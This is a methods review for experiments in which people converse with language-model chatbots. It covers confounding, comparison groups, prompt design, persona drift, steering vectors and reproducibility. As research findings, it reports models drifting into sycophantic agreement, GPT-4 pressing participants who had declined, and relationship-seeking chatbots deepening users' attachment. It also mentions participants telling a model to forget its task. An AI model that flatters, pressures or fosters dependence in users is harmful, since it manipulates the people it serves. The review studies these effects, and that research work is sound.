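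The same words may mean different things even after similar conversations. In Fresh and Shin's example, a chatbot writes "I understand your concern about democratic institutions." This sounds sincere after a long, respectful exchange, but may sound patronizing or sarcastic after several dismissive replies.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested how participants' wording affects an assistant's replies. The researchers took real conversations, rewrote one participant message in each, for instance by making a backward-looking remark forward-looking, and had the assistant reply again. They kept the earlier conversation and the state of the task the same, so systematic changes in the replies came from the rewriting. The main relationships held for four models from three providers. This is direct evidence that participants influence what an assistant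 later tells them, but no participant read the new replies, so the method cannot show how those replies would affect people.

### Features that change together

A researcher who adds "be warm" to a system prompt will probably get replies that are also longer, use more emotional vocabulary and agree with the participant more often. Comparing this prompt with an ordinary one gives a sound estimate of the prompt's effect, but it doesn't show that warmth caused that effect. This problem is separate from the participant's influence on the conversation, since it would remain if everyone in each condition read the same fixed message.

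Hackenburg and colleagues found a link between factual claims and persuasion. They assigned the model's strategies at random, so they could compare the strategies' effects directly. But the strategies with the most facts may have differed in other ways too, so the study offers good evidence about which strategy to choose and weaker evidence that the facts themselves persuaded people.

Researchers can sometimes separate features by varying them independently. In ordinary politics, party and opinion usually go together, so people who talk to a supporter of the other party mostly hear disagreement. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used a GPT-4.1 chatbot whose party and position on an issue could vary separately, so some participants met a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, and others met one from the opposing party that agreed. This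 design separates party from agreement, but it produces some conversations that people would rarely have in everyday life. It also does not guarantee that the chatbot's tone and arguments were the same in every combination.

Researchers can also have a model rewrite a text so that only one feature changes. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) instructed a model to make posts angrier or less angry and preserve everything else. They acknowledge that a model may fail to do this. Their inspections found no significant bias, but they advise later users to check the rewritten texts again.

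Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, deal with bundled features by choosing which texts participants see. Suppose a model writes thousands of social media posts with and without profanity. The profane posts will tend to cover different topics, so showing people a random sample of each kind mixes the effects of profanity and topic. Editing a few posts until they match perfectly removes the difference, but the result may not apply to other posts. Ben-Michael and Branson describe each post by a list of numbers called an embedding, which captures much of its content. They then choose how often to show each post by minimizing, in simplified form,

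(1 − *α*) × (difference between the two groups of posts)² + *α* × (difference from the posts of interest)² + *λ* × (departure from the model's usual output).

The design favours internal validity when *α* is near 0 and external validity when it is near 1. The *λ* term discourages reliance on a few untypical posts. Because the posts must exist before the experiment starts, the method could help a researcher choose a chatbot's opening messages but not its later replies.

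### A statistical remedy for generated texts

In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2026) adjust for the other features of a text after the experiment, without listing them. Their method uses the lists of numbers with which a language model internally represents a text and from which it computes the next token. Researchers can read these numbers if the model's developer has published its weights, the values the model learned in training.

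The researcher assigns prompts at random, and the model writes a text from each prompt or reproduces an existing text exactly. Each text goes to a randomly chosen participant, who reads it and answers a question. The researcher saves the model's internal numbers for the last token, because in such models they carry information about everything before it. The version of Llama 3 that Imai and Nakamura used has 4,096 of these numbers. A neural network condenses them into a summary that helps predict people's answers, with separate predictions for texts with and without the feature of interest. The researcher then estimates from the summary how likely each text was to have the feature, and combines this estimate with the predicted answers to compare texts that are otherwise similar.

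Imai and Nakamura applied this to an earlier survey in which 1,886 people rated biographies of American congressional candidates from 0 to 100. They wanted to know whether military experience made candidates more popular. Biographies that mention it also tend to differ in education, family and length, and only 7 percent of the 5,291 ratings were of candidates with a military background. With the new method, they estimated the effect at 4.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods gave −4.3 and +45.7 points for the same data. The true effect is unknown, but an increase of 46 points is implausible.

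The method relies on several assumptions. The text alone must determine the feature. For example, a biography either mentions military service or does not, regardless of who reads it. The model's internal state must fully determine the text, which usually requires setting the temperature to zero. Imai and Nakamura also advise against using models with memory and processing texts in batches, since either could make one participant's text depend on another's.

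Their most important assumption is separability, which means that one can change the feature while everything else that affects the outcome stays the same. Military service meets this condition fairly well, but warmth may not. If agreeing with someone is part of being warm to them, a reply can't become much warmer without also agreeing more. In simulations where the feature overlapped heavily with another one, Imai and Nakamura's method failed, as did the competing methods. One warning sign is that the summary predicts almost perfectly which texts have the feature, because that leaves no similar texts with and without it to compare.

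Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, suggest defining the feature broadly enough to include whatever must change with it. Their example is a passage's ideological orientation, which nobody can change without also changing its rhetoric and content. By the same reasoning, a researcher could study "warmth including agreement" as one feature, which would make the claim less specific but easier to defend.

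The same paper extends the method to sequences of sentences within a text, using data from a survey about American support for protesters in Hong Kong. Among 2,085 people who read two-sentence texts, an argument about America's existing commitments to Hong Kong changed opinions noticeably when it came in the first sentence but had much less effect in the second. Every participant received a complete text, whereas in a chat the reader writes something between the two sentences. The second sentence of the text could depend on the first, but neither could depend on the reader, so random assignment of the whole text was enough to rule out confounding by the reader's traits.

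The method doesn't carry over simply to chats with several turns, mainly because the model's internal numbers for a reply also reflect what the participant has written so far. Adjusting for them therefore mixes features of the text with features of the person. Setting the temperature to zero makes the method work with a text written in advance, but in a chat it means that each history leads to only one reply under a given prompt. A researcher then can't see what a different reply would have done after the same history unless she also randomizes the prompt at that turn. Many live experiments also use commercial models, whose internal numbers researchers cannot read.

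### What the comparison group decides

An assignment effect is always a difference between two conditions, so the comparison group determines what the study tests. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a language model, while a comparison group talked to the same model about an unrelated topic. Both groups typed to a chatbot and answered the same questions before and after. The comparison also controls for regression to the mean, the tendency of people who give an extreme answer once to give a less extreme one the next time.

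The difference between those groups is the effect of discussing the conspiracy theory with that model, but it does not show whether the facts, the model's politeness or explaining one's belief produced that effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) repeats the design and removes its features one at a time, testing for example whether the AI must appear neutral or give long replies full of information. It also includes conditions with a single AI-written message or an unrelated chat, such as one about cats and dogs. A feature contributed if belief falls less without it, and was unnecessary in that setting if belief falls just as much, though it might still matter where the other features are absent.

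*Just the Facts* also varies how the researchers measure belief. In the original design, participants first explained their evidence and then rated an AI-written summary of their belief. Explaining the evidence might have changed the rating, or the summary might have described a more specific claim than participants would normally defend, so it is unclear what the rating means even with a good comparison group.

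*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) compared two chatbots that talked about politics. In the first of two experiments with representative American samples, an AI reduced polarization on a political issue by 20 percentage points compared with what Walter (2026), the thesis containing the study, calls a neutral chatbot. This design has the advantage of keeping the conversations more similar than if the comparison chatbot discussed an unrelated topic. But a neutral chatbot is hard to build because people may take neutrality as approval, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' pilot work. If the comparison chatbot validates participants' views, it may strengthen them, and the measured effect then combines the first chatbot's moderating influence with the comparison chatbot's hardening influence.

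Walter's second experiment compared the AI with human persuaders, who had a financial incentive, and with a fixed text. All three reduced polarization by about 10 points, and the differences between them were not significant. The two experiments compared the AI with different things, so this result does not necessarily mean that it had become half as effective. The second experiment found no clear gain from replacing a leaflet or a canvasser with a chatbot.

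A study with several comparison groups can answer several questions. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) assigned American adults aged 45 to 75 to one of four conditions. They read a neutral text, patient material written by experts, or a single AI-written message, or they talked to a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out people's own reasons for change. Comparing the chatbot with the neutral text shows whether it has any effect, and comparing it with the expert material shows whether it improves on what clinics already have. The comparison with the single AI message comes closest to showing what conversation adds, though the counselling style may also have changed the content. Everyone had to spend at least three minutes on their material, which reduces differences in time spent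 but doesn't remove them.

Even a carefully chosen control task can differ from the chatbot conversation in unintended ways. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared political arguments with a GPT-5.1 chatbot to a writing task without AI. Participants rated their mental effort at 7.0 on a nine-point scale for the chatbot and 6.4 for the writing. A difference in attitudes between the groups could therefore come partly from the chatbot group thinking harder.

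### Designs that recover some control

The simplest remedy is to fix or randomize the opening message. A researcher who wants to know whether a rude greeting matters can write several rude and several polite ones, assign them at random and use the same system prompt for everyone afterwards. Several versions of each are better than one because a single pair would differ in ways other than rudeness. The chat loses little naturalness, since many real services open with a standard greeting. But this method controls only the beginning of the chat, and the estimated effect includes everything that participants and the chatbot then do in response.

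Researchers can study messages later in the conversation by randomizing single turns. When a chat reaches a chosen point, software that can change the prompt mid-chat randomly has the model write either a civil or an uncivil reply to the history so far. The participant's temperament may have shaped the conversation up to that point, but it cannot influence the random choice. Fresh and Shin note that the result applies only to histories at which the researcher randomizes. A researcher who randomizes only after five turns learns nothing about people who left after three. An uncivil reply may also differ from a civil one in length or content, so the problem of bundled features remains.

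The effect of a message may also depend on the conversation around it. Suppose one uncivil reply lowers trust by 6 points in a friendly conversation, by 2 in a tense one and not at all in a hostile one. If 50 percent of the conversations in a study are friendly, 30 percent tense and 20 percent hostile, the average effect is −3.6. If 10 percent are friendly, 30 percent tense and 60 percent hostile, it is −1.2. Two studies could therefore find different averages even if the effect in each type of conversation were the same. Researchers who randomize turns should report the effect for each type of conversation as well as the average.

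Randomizing a turn makes the conversation less natural when the reply doesn't fit. A sudden insult from a friendly chatbot may seem like a malfunction, and participants would then react to the change as well as to the insult. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) avoided this by randomizing after each conversation. Students in a psychotherapy class practised with an AI-based simulation, and after each session the system gave them one of four review activities with equal probability. The activities differed in whether they included AI feedback and whether students reflected on the whole session or on single utterances. Each student could experience several conditions without interruptions to the practice conversations, but the trial could not show the effect of any single message within them.

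A third remedy is a stronger policy, one that keeps the chatbot in character whatever the participant does. Suppose a stricter prompt makes the uncivil chatbot reach an incivility score of 7 with calm people and 9 with combative ones, instead of 2 and 8. Average trust in that condition falls to 42, and the assignment effect doubles to −6. Incivility now rises by 6 points for both groups, so the instrumental-variable estimate gives them equal weight. (Researchers can also steer some models by changing their internal numbers directly instead of through a prompt.)

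Stronger policies improve comparisons between conditions, but not necessarily comparisons of transcripts within a condition. In the new uncivil condition, calm people end with a trust of 53 and combative people with 31. Dividing the difference of −22 by the 2-point difference in incivility gives −11 per point, which is even further from the true effect than before. A chatbot that stays hostile however kindly people treat it is also less like a human opponent. If the researcher wants to know whether people can calm an argument down, the stricter prompt removes the behaviour she meant to study.

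The most restrictive option is to limit what the chatbot, the participant or both can say. Suppose the chatbot has two possible messages at each turn and the participant chooses among three replies. Before the chatbot's third message, there are 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 possible conversation histories. With 1,000 participants, about 28 people share each history on average, so the researcher can randomize the third message and compare people whose earlier conversations were identical. If participants typed freely, nearly every history would be unique.

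Researchers can also restrict only the structure of a conversation. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization*, rules governed how the conversation progressed while the model wrote the replies. The chatbot's tone was either adversarial or collaborative, and it tried either to win a debate or to find common ground in a discussion. Participants could still answer in their own words. This keeps conversations on a comparable course but does not produce the repeated conversation histories that a short list of replies does.

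Fresh and Shin warn that fixed replies make a conversation easier to study but less realistic, and that their meaning can still depend on what came before. A participant who picks "I disagree" may be irritated, amused or choosing the least bad option on the list. Fixed replies reduce naturalness only slightly in a study of a customer service menu that already works this way, but much more in studies of persuasion or emotional support, where people would normally explain their own reasons.

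## Configuring a language model and keeping it in its condition

A stricter prompt improves an experiment only if the model follows it. In *DiSCoKit*, Banks, Stromer-Galley and colleagues (2026) present software for putting live models into online surveys and warn that system prompts are "not guaranteed controls". The same prompt can produce different behaviour from one session to the next, and it may conflict with the model's training. Researchers therefore choose a model, write a prompt with definitions and examples, plan for unusual messages, test the set-up on simulated and then real participants, score the transcripts for how well the model kept to its role, and freeze the whole set-up before the main study.

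### Three experiments with AI leaders, subordinates and teachers

*Using customized, conversational AI agents in leadership and management research* (Becker, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 789 people in total. All three used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, at a temperature of 0.8.

In the first, participants wrote a social media post promoting a research tool while an "AI leader" called Charlie advised them. Charlie's rating of the post determined a bonus of up to 50 cents. One prompt for Charlie described nine verbal techniques of charismatic speakers, such as metaphors and contrasts, and told the model to use them. The other told it to avoid them and to be logical, neutral and structured. Becker and colleagues kept the second leader rational and positive because comparing a charismatic leader with an unpleasant one would not show what charisma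 adds.

In the second experiment, participants supervised Charlie, who now had to help write the post. The resistant version was meant to act entitled, avoid effort and swing between moods, while the other was meant to be friendly and hard-working. In the third, university students worked on a class assignment with an AI teacher called Robin. The screen displayed either a notice that Robin shared their chats with their human teacher, who was mentioned by name, or a notice that it did not.

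| | Charismatic leader | Resistant subordinate | Confidential teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 172 | 191 | 426 |
| Time allowed | 7 minutes | 5 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Messages sent per person | 3.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| Manipulation check | Charisma +0.91, leadership +0.68 (five-point scales) | Resistance +2.22 and +2.74 (five-point scales) | Confidentiality +2.35 (seven-point scale) |
| Main results | Satisfaction with leader +1.46 (nine-point scale); better posts | Rated performance −0.57, trust −1.36 (five-point scales) | 2.93 messages if confidential, 2.34 if not |

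The charismatic leader's effect on motivation fell just short of significance. Charlie rated the posts 0.84 points higher in the charismatic condition on a ten-point scale, but the Charlie in each condition graded that condition's posts, and the charismatic prompt could have made its grading more generous. A human assistant who did not know the conditions found a difference of 0.70 points, so generous grading probably explains little of the effect, although the human estimate has a margin of error of more than half a point.

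The teacher experiment depended least on how well the model played a role, since the two conditions were meant to differ only in a label and Robin was meant to behave the same way in both. But a student might ask Robin whether the chat was private, and a model with no instructions on this point could contradict the label.

### Choosing the model and writing the prompt

A suitable model has to keep following its instructions for the whole conversation. Becker and colleagues cite OpenAI's instruction-following scores of 69.6 percent for GPT-5 and 40.3 percent for the older GPT-4o. In their own informal tests, the GPT-5 models also kept to leader and follower roles more consistently than earlier ones. Because no standard test covers this ability, they recommend comparing candidate models in a pilot. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found that a model's ranking as an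 everyday chatbot was a poor predictor of how well it could play a villain.

Price is seldom a good reason to use a weak model. Becker and colleagues paid $0.34 to run GPT-4o-mini in a chat experiment in which 191 participants sent 1,066 messages. A model a hundred times as expensive would have cost $34, probably much less than the participants' pay. Speed can matter more, because models that reason before they reply may perform better but keep participants waiting.

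A prompt such as "act like a charismatic leader" is too short, because the model may interpret charisma differently with different participants. Becker and colleagues recommend defining the behaviour precisely, describing the role, the task and the background, and adding many example replies. However, too much background can also cause problems. When they uploaded whole academic papers, the model sometimes answered only from those papers instead of also using its general knowledge. It also makes sense to give the prompts for all conditions the same structure and the same facts about the task, so that differences in knowledge are not confounded with the behaviour under study.

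Participants will also write things the researcher did not expect. They may ask an AI leader for the right answer, paste the entire assignment into the chat, or tell the model to forget the task and tell a joke. The prompt should specify a response to each case the researcher can foresee, such as declining to give the solution or steering the conversation back to the task. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025), a study of a virtual child with which helpline volunteers can practise, takes a stricter approach. It starts from a list of things a trainee counsellor might say. In the version with a language model, a special component handles any message that matches nothing on the list. The researcher can then prepare in detail for the expected messages, and the conversation can still continue when someone writes something else.

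### How models fall out of their roles

A common failure is that the model returns to generic helpfulness. For example, a model playing a subordinate who avoids effort is asked for a draft, writes a polished one and offers to improve it. The transcripts then show complete answers, offers of more help and a style that no longer differs between conditions. Unusual messages often trigger this failure, so a pilot should include plenty of them.

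Excessive agreement is harder to notice because it looks like politeness. For example, a model playing a demanding leader praises a weak draft, or one playing a debating opponent concedes at the first objection. A researcher can test for this by sending the model the same poor counterargument in many pilot conversations and counting how often it abandons its position.

Models may also refuse an unpleasant role or play a milder or cruder version of it. Yi and colleagues had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and had other models score how faithful the portrayals were. The average score fell from 3.21 for heroes and 3.14 for flawed but good characters to 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Under the scoring formula, the drop from heroes to villains equals only a little more than one extra minor inconsistency per performance. For experiments, the kind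 of inconsistency matters more than the size of the drop, because the models often replaced scheming and manipulation with open aggression. An experiment on a manipulative negotiator could thus become one on a rude negotiator, and the researcher might not notice because the model never refused the role.

Becker and colleagues suggest presenting an unpleasant role as a service to the user, for example by telling the model that its rudeness will help employees learn to handle difficult customers. This may prevent refusals but is unlikely to solve the whole problem, since Yi and colleagues had already introduced their task as a job for an expert actor.

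A model can also start in its role and lose it over many turns. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters and continued the conversations for more than 100 rounds. The models became less like their characters and more like the same models without a role. This change was greater when users gave the models practical tasks, such as planning a trip, than when users asked the characters about themselves. Most experiments with AI colleagues or advisers involve practical tasks.

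Very few experiments last 100 rounds, but roles can fade much sooner. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. Four model judges rated the symptoms in every block of four turns on a scale from 0 to 54, without seeing the role's instructions. Without any intervention, the average fell from 27.5 in the first block to 7.6 in the last. According to the fitted trend, about 8 of those 20 points were lost between the first block and the second, by the end of which the student had replied only four times. Some of this early drop may be natural, since people tend to describe their difficulties when they first raise a subject.

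Leins and colleagues also tested remedies, each of which added a temporary message visible only to the model playing the student. The percentages in the table refer to the decline after the second block, when the remedies could start to work.

| Remedy | Reduction in the rate of decline | Average score in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder of the role | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
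| Full description of the role again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| New instruction about the behaviours that had changed | 87% | 18.9 |

In the last remedy, a separate model read the recent conversation and the judges' ratings and wrote a correction. Part of this remedy's advantage comes from targeting the same ratings that were later used to measure success. Sending reminders only after signs of drift worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule, which is easier to describe and repeat. Retraining the model is another option for researchers who are able to do it. *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates public meetings, found less drift in retrained models than in models that only received a prompt.

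Drift may also depend on who is talking to the model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes earlier work in which models moved away from their usual assistant character, particularly in conversations with vulnerable users or about the model itself. If lonely participants cause more drift than others, an average adherence score will hide the difference.

### Piloting with simulated and real participants

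A researcher can find many of these failures before recruiting anyone by having a second model play the participant. Fang, Bravo and colleagues tested this approach in *On LLM Wizards* (2024), with GPT-4 as the hidden operator in a Wizard of Oz study. They first generated 131 conversations between GPT-4 and simulated participants with varied backgrounds on subjects such as electric cars, and automatically scored them for abusive language, emotional tone, repetition and readability.

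The simulated conversations contained almost no abusive language, but GPT-4 repeated itself more and more. The simulations also helped with choosing a temperature. Messages were about equally readable at 0.5 and 1 (average scores of 0.54 and 0.53) but hard to read at 1.5 (0.15). They were more alike at 0.5 than at 1. More detailed instructions also made successive messages more alike, so tighter control may make a counterpart sound repetitive.

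Fang and colleagues then had GPT-4 try to persuade 56 real people to adopt electric cars. GPT-4 repeated itself less with them than with the simulated participants, so the simulation had exaggerated this problem, but it had also failed to reveal others. Two experts read 25 conversations of each kind and found that with real people, GPT-4 kept pressing those who had clearly said no, assumed that participants could charge a car at home overnight, and showed little sympathy when they said electric cars were too expensive.

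The simulated participants were probably too agreeable to expose these faults. Their messages scored 0.71 on a scale of emotional tone from −1 to 1, compared with 0.26 for the real participants' messages. Researchers who use simulated participants should therefore make some of them reluctant, bored, hostile or poor. They will still need real participants to find out which objections people raise.

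Pilots also have to be large enough to catch rare failures. If a failure never occurs in 56 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent; with 131 conversations, that limit falls to about 2 percent. Fang and colleagues saw one type of failure only once, when GPT-4 and the simulated participant swapped roles in a simulated conversation.

Testing large numbers of long conversations takes a lot of resources, but some methods require less. Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each long conversation off at ten points and asked the model the same test questions at each point. *SPASM* (2026) describes a similar check that researchers can run alongside a conversation. Before each turn, a separate copy of the model receives the same prompt and history and answers fixed questions about its role. These answers are kept out of the real conversation. But this method can miss drift.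 Leins and colleagues cite studies in which models still described their roles correctly when asked, although their behaviour in the conversation had already changed.

### What ratings and transcripts can show

Becker and colleagues checked all three of their manipulations using participants' ratings. The ratings are good evidence that people in the two conditions perceived their counterpart differently, which is what matters in a study of perceived charisma or confidentiality. They are weaker evidence of what the model did. For example, one statement on the charisma scale was that Charlie "inspires me to work towards collective goals", which describes an effect on the participant. Someone who liked Charlie for being useful might agree even if Charlie never used a metaphor.

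An average can also hide many failures. The charismatic leader was rated 0.88 standard deviations more charismatic than the other leader. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the charismatic leader gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen person with the other leader only about 73 percent of the time. The ratings may overlap because people judge charisma differently or because the model often failed to use the techniques, and the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

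The difference for the resistant subordinate was much larger, at 3.22 standard deviations on the scale that listed its five kinds of behaviour. People clearly noticed that the model was unpleasant, but a crude caricature would also score highly, and the work on villains suggests that models tend towards caricature. Ratings can also miss faults. The people who talked to GPT-4 about electric cars rated the quality of the conversation 4.4 out of 5 on average, yet the experts found pushiness and false assumptions in the transcripts.

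Asking for ratings can influence the results. Becker and colleagues measured some outcomes after the manipulation check and acknowledge that questions about charisma or resistance may have shown participants what the study was about. They recommend having a separate group do the manipulation check.

Coding the transcripts shows directly how the model behaved. For the charismatic leader, coders who do not know the conditions could count the nine techniques in every reply. The counts would show how many conversations contained hardly any techniques and whether their use faded after the first message. The coders could also check whether the charismatic leader gave longer or better advice. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly counted the considerations their chatbots raised.

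Language models can do most of the coding, but researchers should compare a sample with human judgments, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did with 250 ratings. The four model judges in the ADHD study agreed closely with one another, but people might not agree with them. Researchers also can't tell from transcripts what participants noticed, so a study of perceived behaviour needs participants' ratings as well. When the coding reveals failures, researchers should report how common they were and keep those participants in the main comparison, since dropping them would undo the random assignment.

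### Steering a model from the inside

A prompt offers no fine scale, because nobody knows how much warmer "very warm" is than "warm". Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, used a more precise instrument. It changes a model's activations, the internal numbers that represent each token at each layer of the model. A steering vector, *v*, is a further list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

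new activations = original activations + *λv*.

The multiplier *λ* sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 1 they add one copy, and at −1 they subtract one.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples, each with one reply that tried to build a relationship with the user and one that avoided doing so. The first kind used humour, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in a lasting bond. They then trained a vector so that adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They compared vectors from several layers of two models and chose one from Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights anyone can download.

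In a calibration study, 297 people read conversations at different doses and held live conversations at doses between −1.5 and 1.5. The models seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose increased, while ratings of coherence showed no significant trend. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning mostly stayed within 2 to 5 percent of normal at doses between −1 and 1 but got worse at the extremes, so the main trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

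Kirk and colleagues also compared steering with prompting. They simulated users who asked the AI, midway through a conversation, to act like a close friend or more like a tool. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, models given only a prompt moved by 3.9 to 4.5 points, while the steered model moved by less than 0.25. This is a large advantage for any experiment in which participants might try to change how the model behaves. However, this test used steering doses of −1.5 and 1.5, so it does not show that the milder doses in the main trials were equally robust.

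Steering does not remove the problem of bundled features either. The model's score on a test of sycophancy rose from 36.9 percent at the lowest dose to 88.6 percent at the highest. Like Imai and Nakamura's method, steering cannot be used with most commercial models.

### One session and one month with the steered model

Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with British adults. In one, 1,506 people had a single session with the AI and answered further questions about a month later. In the other, 2,028 people signed up to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90 percent finished. In both trials, they randomly assigned the dose, the kind of topic (emotional or political) and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

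On average over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones on 100-point scales, but no more helpful. They also felt 10.3 points better understood by the relationship-seeking versions and 6.0 points sadder when the week's conversations with them ended. The largest of these effects was on whether people saw the AI as a friend or a tool, with ratings 14.5 points closer to "friend" for the relationship-seeking versions.

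Most of these effects did not increase steadily with the dose. Engagement, attachment, the sense of friendship and the intention to seek AI companionship were all highest at a dose of 0.5 and lower at 1. An experiment with one warm and one cold prompt cannot reveal such a peak, and two teams could get different results just because one used a stronger warm prompt. To place ordinary products on this scale, Kirk and colleagues had a model score replies from 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28.

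On several questions, a single session led to different conclusions than a month of sessions. The table shows the difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. The engagement figures come from the first and twentieth sessions of the month-long trial, and the other rows compare the two trials.

| Outcome | One session | One month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +11 points | +4 points |
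| Intention to seek AI companionship | +1.3 points, not significant | +5.8 points |
| Belief that AI is really conscious | +0.9 points, not significant | +4.9 points |
| Saying goodbye to the AI at the end | No clear effect of dose | Most common at moderate doses |

A researcher who ran only one session would have overestimated the lasting appeal of a relationship-seeking AI and missed its effects on intentions and beliefs. The change in engagement is the best supported of these findings because it was measured in the same group of people over time, with randomly assigned doses. The other comparisons are less certain because Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials. People in the single-session trial also answered the questions about companionship and consciousness a month after their chat, while those in the other trial answered right after one. Part of the difference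 could therefore reflect how recently people had talked to the AI rather than how often.

The goodbye task does not have this timing problem, because both groups did it right after a session. Participants could end the study immediately or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. After a month, 44 percent said goodbye. The odds were about twice as high as after one session, which implies that roughly 28 percent said goodbye in the single-session trial.

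In the month-long trial, people became sadder over time about ending the week's conversations, even as they felt less understood. About 23 percent of participants liked the AI less as the weeks passed but grew sadder about stopping. Kirk and colleagues estimate that this pattern appears in one additional person for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. After four weeks, the dose had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

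### Why the same input can produce different replies

Once the pilots are finished, the researcher has to keep the set-up unchanged, which is harder with a language model than with a questionnaire. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always select the highest-scoring token. A seed fixes the computer's random numbers, so at higher temperatures the draws should be the same each time. Becker and colleagues found that seeds reduced the variation in replies but did not eliminate it. Replies can differ even at a temperature of zero.

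The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and does the same after adding the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

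A provider's computers process requests from many users together in batches. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order in which numbers are added can depend on the size of the batch. A participant's message may therefore lead to slightly different token scores depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this explanation to Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and points out that setting a seed does not prevent this variation, because the seed controls only the random draws.

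These differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny change can reverse their order, so the model continues from a different token. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that a single changed token can make the rest of a reply look completely different. Many systems also save time by storing and reusing their calculations for the earlier part of a text. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines how this can change the output even when the computer handles one request at a time.

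This kind of variation does little harm to a comparison between conditions, since it affects both, but researchers can't expect to reproduce a conversation word for word. It also makes changes in the model harder to detect, because one different reply to a test message doesn't show that the model has changed. Researchers can check for changes by sending a fixed set of messages many times on each day of the study and comparing the average scores of the replies from day to day.

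### Changing models and repeating a study

A change in the model itself is more serious. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's behaviour shifted substantially within a few months in 2023. Becker and colleagues report that providers still routinely update or withdraw models, sometimes without announcing it or changing the version number. In a survey of 100 models by Kirk and colleagues, newer models scored higher on relationship-seeking, by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, so a study that moves to the newest model may also end up with a warmer one.

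Running all conditions at the same time protects the comparison between them, because an update then affects each condition equally often. If the researcher runs one condition in March and the other in May, an update in April could look like an effect of the treatment. In a study that lasts several months, the results may average over two different models even when the conditions are well balanced. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI provides a "system fingerprint" with its replies to help users track such changes. Becker and colleagues recommend repeating the manipulation check during the study.

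Downloading a model and running it on the university's own computers is the most reliable way to keep it. The researcher should also save the software that runs the model. *Same Request, Different Answer* cites a study in which changing only this software moved scores on standard tests by up to 16.6 points. Some of these programs offer a mode that keeps the order of calculations constant, which removes much of the remaining variation. However, a downloaded model may differ from the products people ordinarily use.

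Becker and colleagues ask researchers to report at least the exact model name, all settings, the complete prompt and the relevant features of the chat window. The table adds several items that are needed because of the problems described above.

| What to report | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| Provider, exact model and version, and dates of every session | The same name may later refer to a different model |
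| For a downloaded model, the weights, software version and hardware | The same weights can behave differently in other software |
| Temperature, seed, reasoning mode and limits on length | These change the variety, speed and quality of replies |
| Full prompts for all conditions, with examples and opening messages | Small changes in wording can alter behaviour |
| Reminders or new instructions sent during the chat, and the rule for sending them | They are part of the treatment |
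| The counterpart's name, picture, labels, typing delay and message limits | Participants respond to these as well as to the text |
| Transcripts, where consent and privacy allow, with the prompt in force at each turn | Others can check what the model did |
| Coding rules, rates of each failure and results of the pilots | They show how well the model kept to its condition |

The transcripts and coding rules are especially useful if the original model is no longer available. Another team can give the old prompt to a new model, test it on the original participants' opening messages and score its replies by the same rules. If the scores differ from the original model's, the team can adjust the prompt before recruiting anyone, or report that it is testing a different counterpart.

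## Building the chat and running the sessions

Most live experiments take place inside an ordinary online survey, often run on Qualtrics, a commercial service, or oTree, software for economic experiments. When a participant opens the survey, the platform assigns her a random ID and a random condition. The chat page contains a frame that displays a small web page from a separate research server, whose address includes her ID and condition. When she sends a message, the server sends the system prompt for her condition and the conversation so far to the model's provider. It then shows her the reply and stores both messages with the time and her ID. Later, the researcher uses the ID to match the transcript to her survey answers.

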